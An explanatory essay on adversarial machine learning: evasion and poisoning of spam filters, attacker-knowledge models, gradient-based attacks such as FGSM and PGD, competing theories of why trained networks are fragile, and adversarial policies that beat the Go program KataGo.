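# Adversarial Attacks on Mis-trained Models and How Much an Attacker Must Know

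## What an attack on a trained model is, and what an attacker can know

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on machine-learning models and of defences against them. A machine-learning model is a rule that a computer program has inferred from examples, rather than one a programmer wrote. Such rules sort email, recognise faces and flag malicious files. The inferred rule rarely matches what its makers intended in every case, and an attacker who understands how the inference works can look for the mismatches or cause new ones. How much the attacker must know about the model matters in practice, because its makers can publish some facts about it and keep others secret.

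### A spam filter with two words

Suppose an office wants to keep advertising out of its mail. Someone there collects 200 old messages and labels 100 of them spam and 100 legitimate. These labelled messages are the training data, and each one is an example. A program cannot do arithmetic on prose, so the designers reduce every message to a few measurements, called features. This filter has two: whether the message contains the word "prize", and whether it contains "meeting". It then computes a score,

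$$s = b + w_{\text{prize}}\,x_{\text{prize}} + w_{\text{meeting}}\,x_{\text{meeting}},$$

where each $x$ is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is absent. A score above zero means spam. The numbers $b$, $w_{\text{prize}}$ and $w_{\text{meeting}}$ are the parameters, and training is the search for good values of them.

The search minimizes the loss, which measures how badly a given setting fits the examples. A common choice assigns an example with score $s$ a loss of $\ln(1+e^{-ys})$, where $y=1$ for spam and $y=-1$ for legitimate mail. A spam message that scores 2.94 has a loss of 0.05, and one that scores −0.41, and so gets past the filter, has a loss of 0.92. The training program starts from arbitrary parameters and adjusts them in small steps that lower the total loss, until no step lowers it further. On the messages counted below, it settles at $b=-0.64$, $w_{\text{prize}}=3.58$ and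 $w_{\text{meeting}}=-3.35$.

| Words in the message | Spam examples | Legitimate examples | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| "prize" only | 76 | 4 | 2.94 |
| both | 4 | 6 | −0.41 |
| "meeting" only | 1 | 54 | −3.99 |
| neither | 19 | 36 | −0.64 |

After training, the parameters stay fixed, and the filter computes one score for each incoming message. On its own training data it catches 76 of the 100 spam messages and wrongly blocks 4 legitimate ones. Real filters of this type differ from this one mostly in size. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, trained two of them on 500,000 messages from Hotmail users, with almost 290,000 features. A neural network replaces the single weighted sum with many layers of weighted sums, but it uses examples, parameters and loss in the same way.

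### Where the learned rule departs from the intended one

The office wanted a rule that blocks unsolicited advertising, but training produced one that blocks messages that contain "prize" but not "meeting". The two rules agree on most of the 200 examples, and training can check them only on those examples.

A mis-trained model is a model whose learned rule departs from the intended one, because its data were too few, unrepresentative or corrupted, or because its training objective was wrong. The toy filter can go wrong in each of these ways. Only ten examples contain both words, so a handful of different messages could have changed how it classifies that combination. If all 200 examples came from a department that spends its days in meetings, the filter will treat the word "meeting" as much stronger evidence of legitimate mail than it is in the rest of the company. The loss also penalizes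 blocking a contract only as heavily as letting through an advert, although the office would consider blocking the contract far worse.

The training examples also provide no information about some inputs. If we add a third feature for the word "casino", which appears in none of the 200 messages, its weight has no effect on the loss, so training leaves it at its initial value. *Wild Patterns*, a history of the field by Biggio and Roli (2017), describes regions with few training examples as blind spots, which a training algorithm can assign to any class with almost no increase in training loss.

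By this definition, nearly every useful model is mis-trained to some degree, but many of the faults do little harm because ordinary inputs seldom trigger them. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy from the US standards agency NIST, excludes accidental inaccuracy and covers only cases where somebody deliberately looks for a fault.

### Two points of attack

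A spammer can leave the filter alone and change the message. The advert with "prize" scores 2.94. If the spammer adds a line about a meeting, the score falls to −0.41 and the advert arrives. This is an evasion attack, and the altered message is an adversarial example: an input that someone has changed on purpose so that a trained model gets it wrong. Writing "pr1ze" also works, since the filter then finds neither word. Spammers were doing both before researchers wrote about it. Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004), in *Adversarial Classification*, report that they inserted "non-spam" words and broke up the suspicious ones with stray punctuation. On the Hotmail filters, Lowd and Meek simulated attackers who needed a median of 10 to 34 changed words per message, depending on the filter and on the word list they drew from. (That leaves out the runs, 16 percent for one filter and 28 percent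 for the other, in which the search never got a first foothold.)

In a poisoning attack, the attacker instead adds or alters training examples so that the model learns something false. Suppose a rival wants the office to miss the minutes of a prize committee, which contain both "meeting" and "prize" and currently get through the filter. The rival sends twenty more adverts, all with the word "meeting" and sixteen of them with "prize" as well. The office correctly labels them spam and retrains on all 220 messages. The weight of "meeting" moves from −3.35 to −1.74, the other two parameters stay the same, and a message with both words now scores 1.20, so the filter blocks the minutes. It also blocks ten of the original 100 legitimate messages, up from four. The retrained filter has also closed the loophole that the evading spammer relied on, so two attackers with different aims can interfere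 with each other.

Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, did the same to SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They made it useless with 101 planted messages against a training set of 10,000, about 1 percent. That percentage makes the attack look somewhat smaller than it was, because each planted message contained a whole dictionary. In one version of the attack, when planted messages were 2 percent of the total, they contained more than six times as many words as all the genuine mail together.

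Attackers also differ in which errors they want. An untargeted attack succeeds with any error. A targeted attack needs a particular one, but authors disagree about whether that means an error on a particular input or a particular wrong answer. Biggio and Roli ask separately whether the attacker cares about each. A spam filter can give only one wrong answer for each message, so the attacker can choose only which messages it gets wrong. A model that sorts photographs into a thousand classes can give many wrong answers, and making it mistake a stop sign for anything else is easier than making it mistake the sign for a speed-limit sign. In work on evasion, "targeted" often refers to a particular wrong answer, while in work on poisoning it usually refers to particular inputs, such as the minutes of one committee.

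### Four things an attacker can know

Biggio and Roli write the attacker's knowledge as a list with four entries,

$$\theta = (D, X, f, w).$$

$D$ is the training data, here the 200 labelled messages. $X$ is the feature representation, and here the filter checks only for "prize" and "meeting". $f$ is the learning algorithm, including the form of the score and the loss that training minimises. $w$ is the trained parameters. A hat over a symbol means that the attacker has only an estimate or a substitute. A spammer who has gathered some office mail from elsewhere has $\hat{D}$, and can train a filter on it to get $\hat{w}$. That filter is a surrogate model, which the attacker owns and uses in place of the hidden target.

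| Attacker | Knowledge | With the toy filter |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | $(D, X, f, w)$ | Has the 200 messages, the two words, the formula and the three numbers |
| Gray-box, substitute data | $(\hat{D}, X, f, \hat{w})$ | Knows the two words and the formula, collects other mail and trains a copy |
| Gray-box, substitute data and algorithm | $(\hat{D}, X, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | Knows the two words, and trains some other kind of filter on them |
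| Black-box | $(\hat{D}, \hat{X}, \hat{f}, \hat{w})$ | Knows that this is a spam filter for an office, and perhaps sees its verdicts |

The NIST definitions follow the same order. Vassilev and colleagues call an attack white-box if the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data, architecture and training settings. This includes knowledge of any defence in place, so white-box attacks include adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs around the defence. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system but may be able to send the model inputs and read its answers. Gray-box attacks cover everything in between. For example, the attacker may know the architecture but not the parameters, or may know the features and have data from the same source as the training data.

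One of NIST's gray-box examples is an attacker who has the model and its parameters but not the training data. Anyone who downloads a model with published parameters but withheld training data is in that position. Lacking the data barely hinders evasion, because the score of a message and the best way to change it depend only on $X$, $f$ and $w$. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017, the later online version of a 2013 paper) accordingly defines perfect knowledge as the feature space, the type of classifier and the trained model, with no mention of training data. For evasion, this is the more useful meaning of "white-box".

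In poisoning, by contrast, $D$ and $f$ matter more than the present parameters, because a planted message takes effect through the next round of training, alongside all the other examples. An attacker who has $D$, $X$ and $f$ but not $w$ can usually produce a close approximation of $w$. Anyone who copies the table of counts above and minimises the same loss will get the same three numbers. With a large neural network the copy is less exact, because training involves random choices.

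Researchers have long disagreed about whether real attackers have white-box knowledge. Dalvi and colleagues assumed that spammer and filter know everything about each other, but granted that this was unlikely in practice. A year later Lowd and Meek called the assumption "unrealistic" and studied an attacker who has to gather information about the filter. Both assumptions are useful. A white-box test estimates the worst that can happen, and a test against a weaker attacker can be badly misleading. Biggio and Roli describe a detector for malicious PDF files whose designers, in 2013, attacked it as aggressively as they could conceive and got only 0.025 percent of the malicious files past it. The designers credited the detector's nonlinear form, but their attack was suited to linear filters like the one above. A method that used the gradient (the list of numbers that describe how the score changes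 when each part of the input changes slightly) soon defeated detectors of the same nonlinear type.

### Why "black-box" rarely means ignorance

The hats in the bottom row of the table stand for estimates, and Biggio and Roli insist that these estimates always contain some information. An attacker knows what the model is for, as any user does, and can infer that a model that tells animals apart was trained on pictures of animals and that its input features are pixels if it takes images. The attacker must also have some idea of which changes could matter. For example, some malware detectors run a suspicious program and monitor its behavior. Padding the program with code that never executes has no effect on such a detector, and an attacker who does not know this will learn nothing from the detector's outputs.

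Lowd and Meek designed their experiments to do without perfect knowledge, but their attacker still had a good deal of information and access. The attacker could not see the filter's weights, but started with one message that the filter blocked and one that it passed, could send as many test messages as needed, and had a list of plausible words. In the largest version, the list held 23,000 English words that occurred among the filter's features. A spammer could get all of this without much trouble.

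So the label "black-box" alone reveals little about how hard an attack was, and a success rate can be interpreted only alongside a list of what the attacker started with. Suya and Hong (2023), in *SoK*, found that papers on black-box attacks against image classifiers make very different assumptions about what the attacker has. They sort this work by how detailed the model's outputs are, whether the attacker can keep sending inputs and adjusting, and the amount and quality of the attacker's related data. The sorting changed some results. When they gave an older, seemingly weaker method the surrogate models that its setting allowed, the new results overturned a later paper's claim to have beaten that method.

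### Knowing is not the same as being able to change

An attacker may know every example in $D$ and have no way to alter one. If the toy filter's 200 messages were on a public website, a spammer could train a perfect copy of the filter from them, but could not poison the original unless the office added new mail and retrained. Just as commonly, an attacker can add to the training data without having seen any of it. If the office retrains on the mail it receives, a stranger who has never seen its mailbox can add examples by sending mail.

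Vassilev and colleagues list an attacker's capabilities separately from the attacker's knowledge. An attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs to the finished model, or the source code of the learning algorithm. An attacker may also have query access, which means sending inputs and receiving answers. The sixth entry is a restriction under which the attacker can plant training examples but someone else labels them. Evasion requires control of inputs, and most poisoning requires control of some training data. Backdoors require both, because the attacker plants them in training and later triggers them with a chosen signal. Query access doesn't fit neatly into this division, since it is a capability used mainly to gain knowledge.

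The spam experiments of Nelson and colleagues vary what the attacker knows but keep the attacker's capabilities fixed. The attacker can write the body of a message but not its headers, and the victim always trains on the planted messages as spam. The researchers represent the attacker's knowledge as the probability that each word will appear in the victim's next legitimate message. An attacker who knows nothing about that message does best by putting every word of the language into the planted mail, which the researchers approximated with a dictionary of 98,568 English words. If the attacker knows the exact text of a message to be suppressed, the words of that message are enough, so the attack is shorter and targets only that message.

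An attacker's capability has limits that knowledge of the model cannot remove. A spammer can get an advert past a filter by deleting the product's name, but the advert then fails to sell the product. Biggio and colleagues point out that someone disguising a malicious PDF file cannot feasibly remove content from it, and that adding content may change several features at once. Even an attacker who knows all the model's weights may therefore be unable to make the most effective changes to the file.

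### How the field began

Theoretical work on hostile training data dates back to at least 1985, when Leslie Valiant proposed that a fixed share of a learner's examples might be wrong in any way. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, first presented in 1988, asked how large a share a learner can tolerate. Their adversary knows the true rule, the source of the examples and the learner's current internal state, and has unlimited computing power. It is therefore a white-box poisoner, limited only by the share of examples it can corrupt. Theorists still study variants. Blanc, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?*, compare an adversary who corrupts a random subset of the examples with one who picks the subset. Practical work started with spam, in the papers of 2004 and 2005 by Dalvi and colleagues and by Lowd and Meek,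 and for some years many researchers hoped that more complicated models would hold up better than linear filters. Two groups ended that hope in 2013. Biggio and colleagues were trying to get malicious files past detectors, and showed that an attacker can use gradients to evade nonlinear classifiers too, including small neural networks. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, wanted to understand what image-recognition networks had learned. They searched for the smallest change that would make a network misclassify a picture, and for every picture they tried, they found one that people could hardly see. They named the altered pictures "adversarial examples". Many of these also fooled networks that the researchers had trained separately on different data, so they were hard to dismiss as quirks of one badly trained model.

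## Why trained models contain errors, and how an attacker with full knowledge finds them

Szegedy and colleagues found their altered pictures by running a slow numerical search for each one. An attacker who knows the model's parameters can often find one in a single step. The reason is easiest to see in a model with no hidden layers.

### A linear classifier with 10,000 features

Suppose a classifier of the same form as the spam filter has 10,000 continuous features, like the brightness of a pixel, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker may change each feature by at most 0.05. Researchers call such a limit the perturbation budget, write it as ε (epsilon), and usually make it small enough that a person would hardly notice the change.

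If the attacker moves every feature by 0.05 in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by

$$\varepsilon\sum_i |w_i| = 0.05\times 10{,}000\times 0.01 = 5.$$

Moving every feature the other way lowers it by 5. An attacker who does not know the signs has to guess them. About half the guesses are wrong, the contributions nearly cancel, and the score typically moves by only

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i w_i^2} = 0.05\times 0.01\times\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05.$$

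Both attackers change every feature by the same amount, but the one who knows the signs of the weights moves the score 100 times as far, a factor equal to the square root of the number of features. The factor is smaller when a few weights are much larger than the rest, because most features then barely affect the score. An attacker who has most of the signs right keeps part of the advantage.

Whether a shift of 5 is large depends on the scores that ordinary examples get. Suppose that features with positive weights average 0.02 in class A and −0.02 in class B, that features with negative weights do the reverse, and that each feature varies independently around its average with a standard deviation of 1. One feature alone identifies the class 50.8 percent of the time. The score combines 10,000 of these features. For class A it averages 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so the classifier is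 right 97.7 percent of the time. Changes with random signs leave accuracy at about 97.7 percent. The informed attacker moves the average from 2 to −3, which reduces accuracy to 0.1 percent.

A rule with weights of equal size is already the most accurate possible for examples like these, so more data would not help. The classifier is mis-trained only because its objective counted errors on ordinary examples, when its makers also wanted it to ignore changes too small to matter.

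### Gradients and the fast gradient sign method

In a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is the list of weights. In a neural network, the effect of one pixel depends on the others, so the gradient varies from picture to picture, but the attacker can compute it for any given picture. Training uses backpropagation to compute how the loss changes with each parameter. The attacker can use the same method to compute how the loss changes with each pixel while holding the parameters fixed. This takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network for all the pixels together. Someone without the parameters could estimate the same numbers by altering one pixel at a time, but would have to send the model thousands of inputs for a single small picture.

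For small enough changes, the network behaves like a linear classifier with the gradient as its weights. Write $L(x,y)$ for the loss on picture $x$ with correct label $y$, $g$ for its gradient and $\delta$ for the change:

$$L(x+\delta,y)\approx L(x,y)+\sum_i \delta_i g_i.$$

If no $\delta_i$ may exceed ε in size, the sum is largest when each one equals ε times the sign of $g_i$. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2015), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into an attack, the fast gradient sign method:

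$$x' = x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x,y)\big).$$

In the best-known example from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", a network labelled a picture "panda" with 57.7 percent confidence and the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3 percent. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer computes the loss for that answer instead of the correct one, then changes the pixels in the direction that reduces this loss, which makes the wrong answer more likely.

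Taking the sign of the gradient is correct only for this kind of budget. When the budget instead limits the straight-line distance between the original image and the changed one, the best change is proportional to the gradient, so the pixels with the most influence change most.

### Projected gradient descent

A gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of a picture. By the time every pixel has moved by the full budget, the slope may have changed, and the step may have overshot. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient at each one. Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) made it the standard test in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Its update rule is

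$$x^{(k+1)}=\Pi_S\Big(x^{(k)}+\eta\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(k)},y)\big)\Big).$$

Here $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps. The attacker computes the gradient at that picture, keeps only the signs, and moves every pixel by the step size η, which is smaller than ε. The result may lie outside the budget. The projection $\Pi_S$ then replaces it with the nearest permitted picture, in which no pixel differs from the original by more than ε or leaves the valid range of brightness. Suppose a pixel starts at 0.40, the budget is 0.03 and the step is 0.01. Three upward steps take the pixel to 0.43. A fourth would take it to 0.44, and the projection puts it back at 0.43. If the gradient later changes sign at that pixel, the next step lowers it to 0.42. (The method climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better name, but "descent" has stuck.)

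The search can stop at a local maximum, so attackers usually repeat it from several random starting points within the budget. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) used five starting points and 50 steps, each a quarter of the budget in size.

An attack that takes several steps can find many more errors than a one-step attack. Madry and colleagues attacked a conventionally trained network that correctly classified 95.2 percent of pictures from CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small photographs in ten classes. When the attacks could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 levels on a 256-level scale, accuracy fell to 32.7 percent under the one-step method and to 3.5 percent under projected gradient descent. They also trained a network on one-step adversarial examples. It correctly classified 95.1 percent of new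 one-step examples but none of the examples from projected gradient descent.

Because of results like these, researchers report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still gets right under the worst change within the budget. Nobody can try every change, so they run several strong attacks and count the inputs the model still gets right. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that this gives an upper limit on robust accuracy, because a better attack might succeed where these failed. This applies especially to defences that make the gradient uninformative, where the attacker has to adapt the method.

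### Does local linearity explain it?

None of these attacks depends on a theory of why the errors exist, but the theories matter because they differ on what would remove the errors and whether a second model would share them. Salvatore and colleagues say researchers have reached no consensus, and *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) still lists five separate proposals.

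Goodfellow and colleagues attribute these errors to linearity. Networks consist largely of weighted sums, and designers favour nearly linear components because they are easier to train. Small changes therefore add up much as they do in the 10,000-feature classifier. The success of a single gradient step supports this view. But Salvatore and colleagues object that if networks were linear across the whole budget, the gradient would be the same everywhere in it and further steps would gain nothing. The gap between 32.7 and 3.5 percent supports their objection.

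Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that adding features increases the ordinary difference between classes as well as the effect of an attack. In the linear example, the attack moves the score by $0.05\sum|w_i|$, which is 2.5 times the average example's distance from the threshold, $0.02\sum|w_i|$. The number of features doesn't change this ratio, but it does affect the classifier's accuracy. With 100 features of this quality, the classifier would be right only 58 percent of the time, too rarely to be useful. Linearity therefore explains how small changes add up, but not why a trained model relies on features that differ so little between the classes.

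### Predictive features that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argue in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that models rely on non-robust features because these help predict the correct label. A feature is non-robust if it predicts the label in ordinary data but a small change to the input can make it indicate the wrong one. Training that rewards only accuracy does not discourage a model from using such features.

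Suppose the linear example has one more feature, which averages 1 in class A and −1 in class B, with a standard deviation of 0.5. It stands for something a person would look at, such as the shape of an ear. A rule that uses only this feature is right 97.7 percent of the time, and 97.1 percent when an attacker moves it by 0.05. The most accurate rule for ordinary examples combines it with the 10,000 weak features and is right 99.8 percent of the time, but only 22 percent under attack. Training for accuracy leads to this combined rule, which gains about two percentage points on ordinary examples and loses nearly all resistance to the attack.

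To test whether real networks use patterns of this kind, Ilyas and colleagues altered the CIFAR-10 training pictures. For each picture, they picked a class at random and used projected gradient descent to change the picture slightly until a trained network assigned it to that class. They then labelled the picture with that class, so a person might see a dog labelled "cat". They trained a new network from scratch on these pictures alone and tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled ones. It classified 63.3 percent of them correctly, compared with the 10 percent expected from guessing.

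Only the small alterations in those pictures were connected with the labels, so they must have contained patterns that also occur in real cats. In a second, harder version of the experiment, the researchers always chose the next class in a fixed order, so every dog had the same wrong label. A network that learned from the visible animals would have got almost every test picture wrong, but the new network got 43.7 percent right.

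The experiment is strong evidence that some adversarial examples contain predictive patterns, but not that all do. In a published reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learned almost nothing about ordinary pictures. The original experiment is also consistent with more than one explanation of what happens inside the network. Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that the alterations activate overlapping combinations of useful internal circuits, and that the new network learns from those.

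People can perceive these patterns to some extent. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) cites evidence that some examples that fool networks also fool people who see them only briefly.

### Rules that fit the data equally well

Training can also produce a fragile rule when a sturdier one would fit the data equally well. Suppose the 10,000 features come in 5,000 pairs, and the two features in each pair are equal in every training example, as neighbouring pixels nearly are. Only the sum of their two weights affects the scores on the training data, so weights of 0.01 and 0.01 give exactly the same answers there as weights of 0.11 and −0.09. An attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.05 can move the score by 5 if every pair has the first weights, and by 50 if every pair has the second.

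The training loss is the same for both rules. Each training step changes both weights of a pair by the same amount, so any difference between them keeps its random initial value, as the weight for "casino" did in the spam filter. A penalty on large weights, which many training programs include, would remove this difference. Tanay and Griffin describe a similar fault in geometric terms. The boundary between two classes can tilt along directions in which the training data hardly vary, until it runs close to the examples, without reducing accuracy.

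An attacker exploits such a tilt by making the two members of a pair unequal, which never happens in real data. This fits a common explanation, which *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* also gives, that adversarial examples work because they lie outside the range of natural inputs. That cannot be the only explanation, because Stutz and colleagues (2019, cited by Salvatore and colleagues) also found adversarial examples inside that range.

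Many of the adversarial examples that Szegedy and colleagues built also fooled separately trained networks. Errors that were arbitrary leftovers of training should differ from one model to the next, so a good part of the errors must come from something the networks share.

### Concepts that overlap inside the network

Another explanation looks for the fault in how networks represent what they have learned. A layer with 512 outputs turns each picture into a point in a space of 512 dimensions, and a network can represent a concept, such as fur, as a direction in that space. At most 512 directions can be perpendicular to one another. If a network represents more concepts than that, some of the directions must overlap, and activating one concept slightly activates others. Researchers call this superposition. (They also call the concepts "features", a word that here means the model's inputs.)

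The overlaps do little harm on ordinary inputs because only a few concepts are present at a time, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 200 concepts each overlap the concept "cat" by 0.05, adding 0.1 of each produces a false "cat" signal of 200 × 0.1 × 0.05 = 1, which is as strong as a real one. The arithmetic is the same as for the linear classifier, with internal directions in place of input features.

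*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) proposed a connection between superposition and adversarial vulnerability after finding that the vulnerability of small artificial networks more than tripled as superposition formed. Its conclusions about how far this applied in practice were tentative. Gorton and Lewis extended the experiment using networks that had to compress 100 concepts into 20 neurons and then recover them. Making the concepts rarer in the data increased superposition, and vulnerability generally rose with it, except for a dip when the networks arranged concepts in opposite pairs. Training on adversarial examples reduced superposition.

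Gorton and Lewis could not adjust superposition directly in ResNet18, a real image classifier, so they compared versions trained to resist attacks of different strengths. The more resistant versions were easier to reconstruct from a small number of concepts at a time, which they take as a sign of less superposition. This is evidence that resistance changes what goes on inside a network, but it does not show that superposition causes the vulnerability. Their other measurement is closer to the proposed mechanism. In the network's last stage, an ordinary picture activated 126 concepts on average, and one altered by projected gradient descent activated 351.

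Stevinson and colleagues derived what an attack should look like if superposition is the cause. Their toy network compresses an input $x$ to $h=W_e x$, which has fewer dimensions than there are classes, and then scores each class $c$ by the overlap of $h$ with a direction $w_c$. The best change of a given length for turning class $j$ into class $k$ is

$$\delta\propto W_e^{\top}(w_k-w_j).$$

Each input therefore changes in proportion to how much its direction overlaps the line from one class to the other, even if the input is unrelated to either class. The changes that projected gradient descent found closely matched this pattern, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 would be perfect agreement and random directions gave 0. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples, because the network had room to learn the true rule and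 there was no mismatch for an attacker to find.

The same formula explains less about ordinary image classifiers. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer before the output of a vision transformer, a common type of image network, and checked whether overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's side effects on other classes. For example, making the model classify a truck as a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". When the layer had two dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation was 0.89, but ordinary accuracy fell to 58.7 percent. With ten dimensions, accuracy was 89.3 percent and the correlation was only 0.16. Yet the conventional CIFAR-10 network that Salvatore and colleagues examined had an ordinary accuracy of 94.8 percent and a robust accuracy of zero, so overlapping class directions can hardly be the main reason for its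 vulnerability. Stevinson and colleagues claim that superposition is sufficient for vulnerability, but not that it is necessary.

### What clean neurons would mean for superposition

In late 2026, several groups questioned whether networks pack unrelated concepts together as much as researchers had assumed. Much of the original evidence came from single neurons that responded to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers misread this evidence. When he retrained the image network InceptionV1 with later improvements to its architecture, at the same size and on the same data, 99 to 100 percent of the neurons in its last layer became easy to interpret. He estimates that about 90 percent of neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main function, if each neuron's positive and negative outputs are counted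 separately.

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied what neurons add to a language model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled.

Not everyone accepts the broader conclusion. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and found that larger models need a smaller share of their neurons for each word or word fragment, but a larger number. The biggest Gemma 3 model needs about twenty times as many neurons as the smallest.

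If the findings hold, they weaken the version of the superposition account in which attackers exploit neurons that unrelated concepts share. They also remove much of the reason to expect heavy superposition in real networks. But superposition concerns directions, which need not line up with neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains that a neuron can respond to several concepts whose directions are perpendicular, which leaves no overlap to exploit. Directions can also overlap even when neurons are clean. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects clean neurons in language models but superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. Some overlap is unavoidable, however clean the neurons are, when a network chooses among more outputs than it has dimensions, as ResNet-18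 does with 1,000 classes in 512 dimensions.

The evidence for clean neurons also comes mostly from strong activations on ordinary inputs, while the attack that Gorton and Lewis describe adds up many weak ones. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in a language model and raised its loss by only 2.9 percent. (Lewis is also a co-author.) Weak activations therefore matter little on ordinary text, but an attacker chooses inputs that make them add up. Cammarata's two versions of InceptionV1 would allow a more direct test. If shared neurons cause the vulnerability, the clean version should resist the same attacks much better than the original.

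### Exponential misalignment

Salvatore and colleagues consider all the inputs that a network gives a particular label with more than 90 percent confidence, and compare this set with the pictures that people would label the same way. To sample the set for "cat", they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network's confidence in "cat" passes 90 percent. With conventional networks, the resulting images still look like noise.

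They then measure how many dimensions the samples spread across. One of their measures is the participation ratio,

$$d=\frac{\big(\sum_j\lambda_j\big)^2}{\sum_j\lambda_j^2},$$

where each $\lambda_j$ is the amount of variation along one of a set of perpendicular directions. If ten directions vary equally and the rest not at all, $d$ is 10. For real CIFAR-10 pictures of one class, it is about 10. For the inputs that a conventional network confidently assigns to the class, it is about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. Volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so the network accepts vastly more inputs as cats than people do, and Salvatore and colleagues call the discrepancy exponential misalignment. CLIP, a network that matches pictures with captions, gave much the same figures for "a photo of a bedroom" and for a string of random letters.

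The researchers argue geometrically that a set that spreads through nearly every dimension must pass close to any given picture. Two random points among the 3,072-number pictures have an average squared distance of 3,072/6 = 512. If one of them can slide freely along $d$ dimensions to get closer to the other, this falls to about (3,072 − $d$)/6, which is 510 for 10 dimensions and 2 for 3,060. Real sets have limited extent, so the researchers also made a more realistic calculation using ellipsoids of about the right volume, in which the distance falls from about 500 to about 50. A budget of 8 brightness steps allows a squared distance of at most 3, so this calculation gives the right trend but not the closeness that attackers find in practice.

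If this account is right, more resistant networks should have lower-dimensional sets, and the researchers found this pattern across 18 networks. The sets of the most resistant networks still had about 250 dimensions. In a few of these networks' lowest-dimensional classes, the samples began to look recognisably like horses, dogs and deer.

However, this evidence is partly circular, because the measurement partly restates the fragility it is supposed to explain. If a tiny change can make a network confidently classify any noise picture as a cat, then samples that start from noise will remain almost as spread out as the noise, and a fragile network will score a high dimension for that reason alone. The measurement does provide a comparison across whole classes of input. It also provides evidence against blaming the number of pixels, since all 18 networks received pictures of the same size but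 differed greatly in resistance.

These explanations are largely compatible. In the linear example, training selects weak features because they predict the label, their effects add up linearly, and the model therefore accepts far more inputs than people would recognise. I put most weight on the predictive patterns, because Ilyas and colleagues showed that they were present by training a network on them alone.

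### A gap in training coverage: the Go programs

The errors described so far involve changes to the input that are too small to see. A model can also fail on inputs that look very different from its training data, and the clearest case comes from the board game Go. KataGo, an open-source program that plays far better than any human, learned by playing against itself, so its training data contain mostly positions that arise when strong, similar players meet.

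Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. A Go position can't be changed by a tiny amount because each stone is either on a point or not, and the researchers did not use KataGo's gradients. Their program could evaluate any position with KataGo's network, and it used this to predict KataGo's replies while planning its own moves. By the usual definitions, this is gray-box access. A real attacker could have had more access, since KataGo's parameters are public.

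An early version of the attack won on a technicality, by getting KataGo to pass too soon under one set of scoring rules. After the researchers blocked that trick, further training produced an attack that works through ordinary play. The attacking program lets KataGo build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds the ring. KataGo's network rates the ring as safe until it can no longer be saved, and losing so many stones decides the game.

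The attacking program won more than 97 percent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. Letting KataGo search further ahead helped only partly. It still lost 72 percent of games when it searched ten million positions per move, far more than in normal play. The attacking program does not win by playing Go well. It also beat other superhuman programs it had never trained against, though far less often.

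People can repeat the attack without computer help. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur who co-wrote the paper, studied the attacking program's games and then won more than 90 percent of his own unassisted games against a KataGo-based player on a public server. Using the weakness took only a description of the ring and some skill at Go, although finding it had required a great deal of computing and the ability to run KataGo's network at will.

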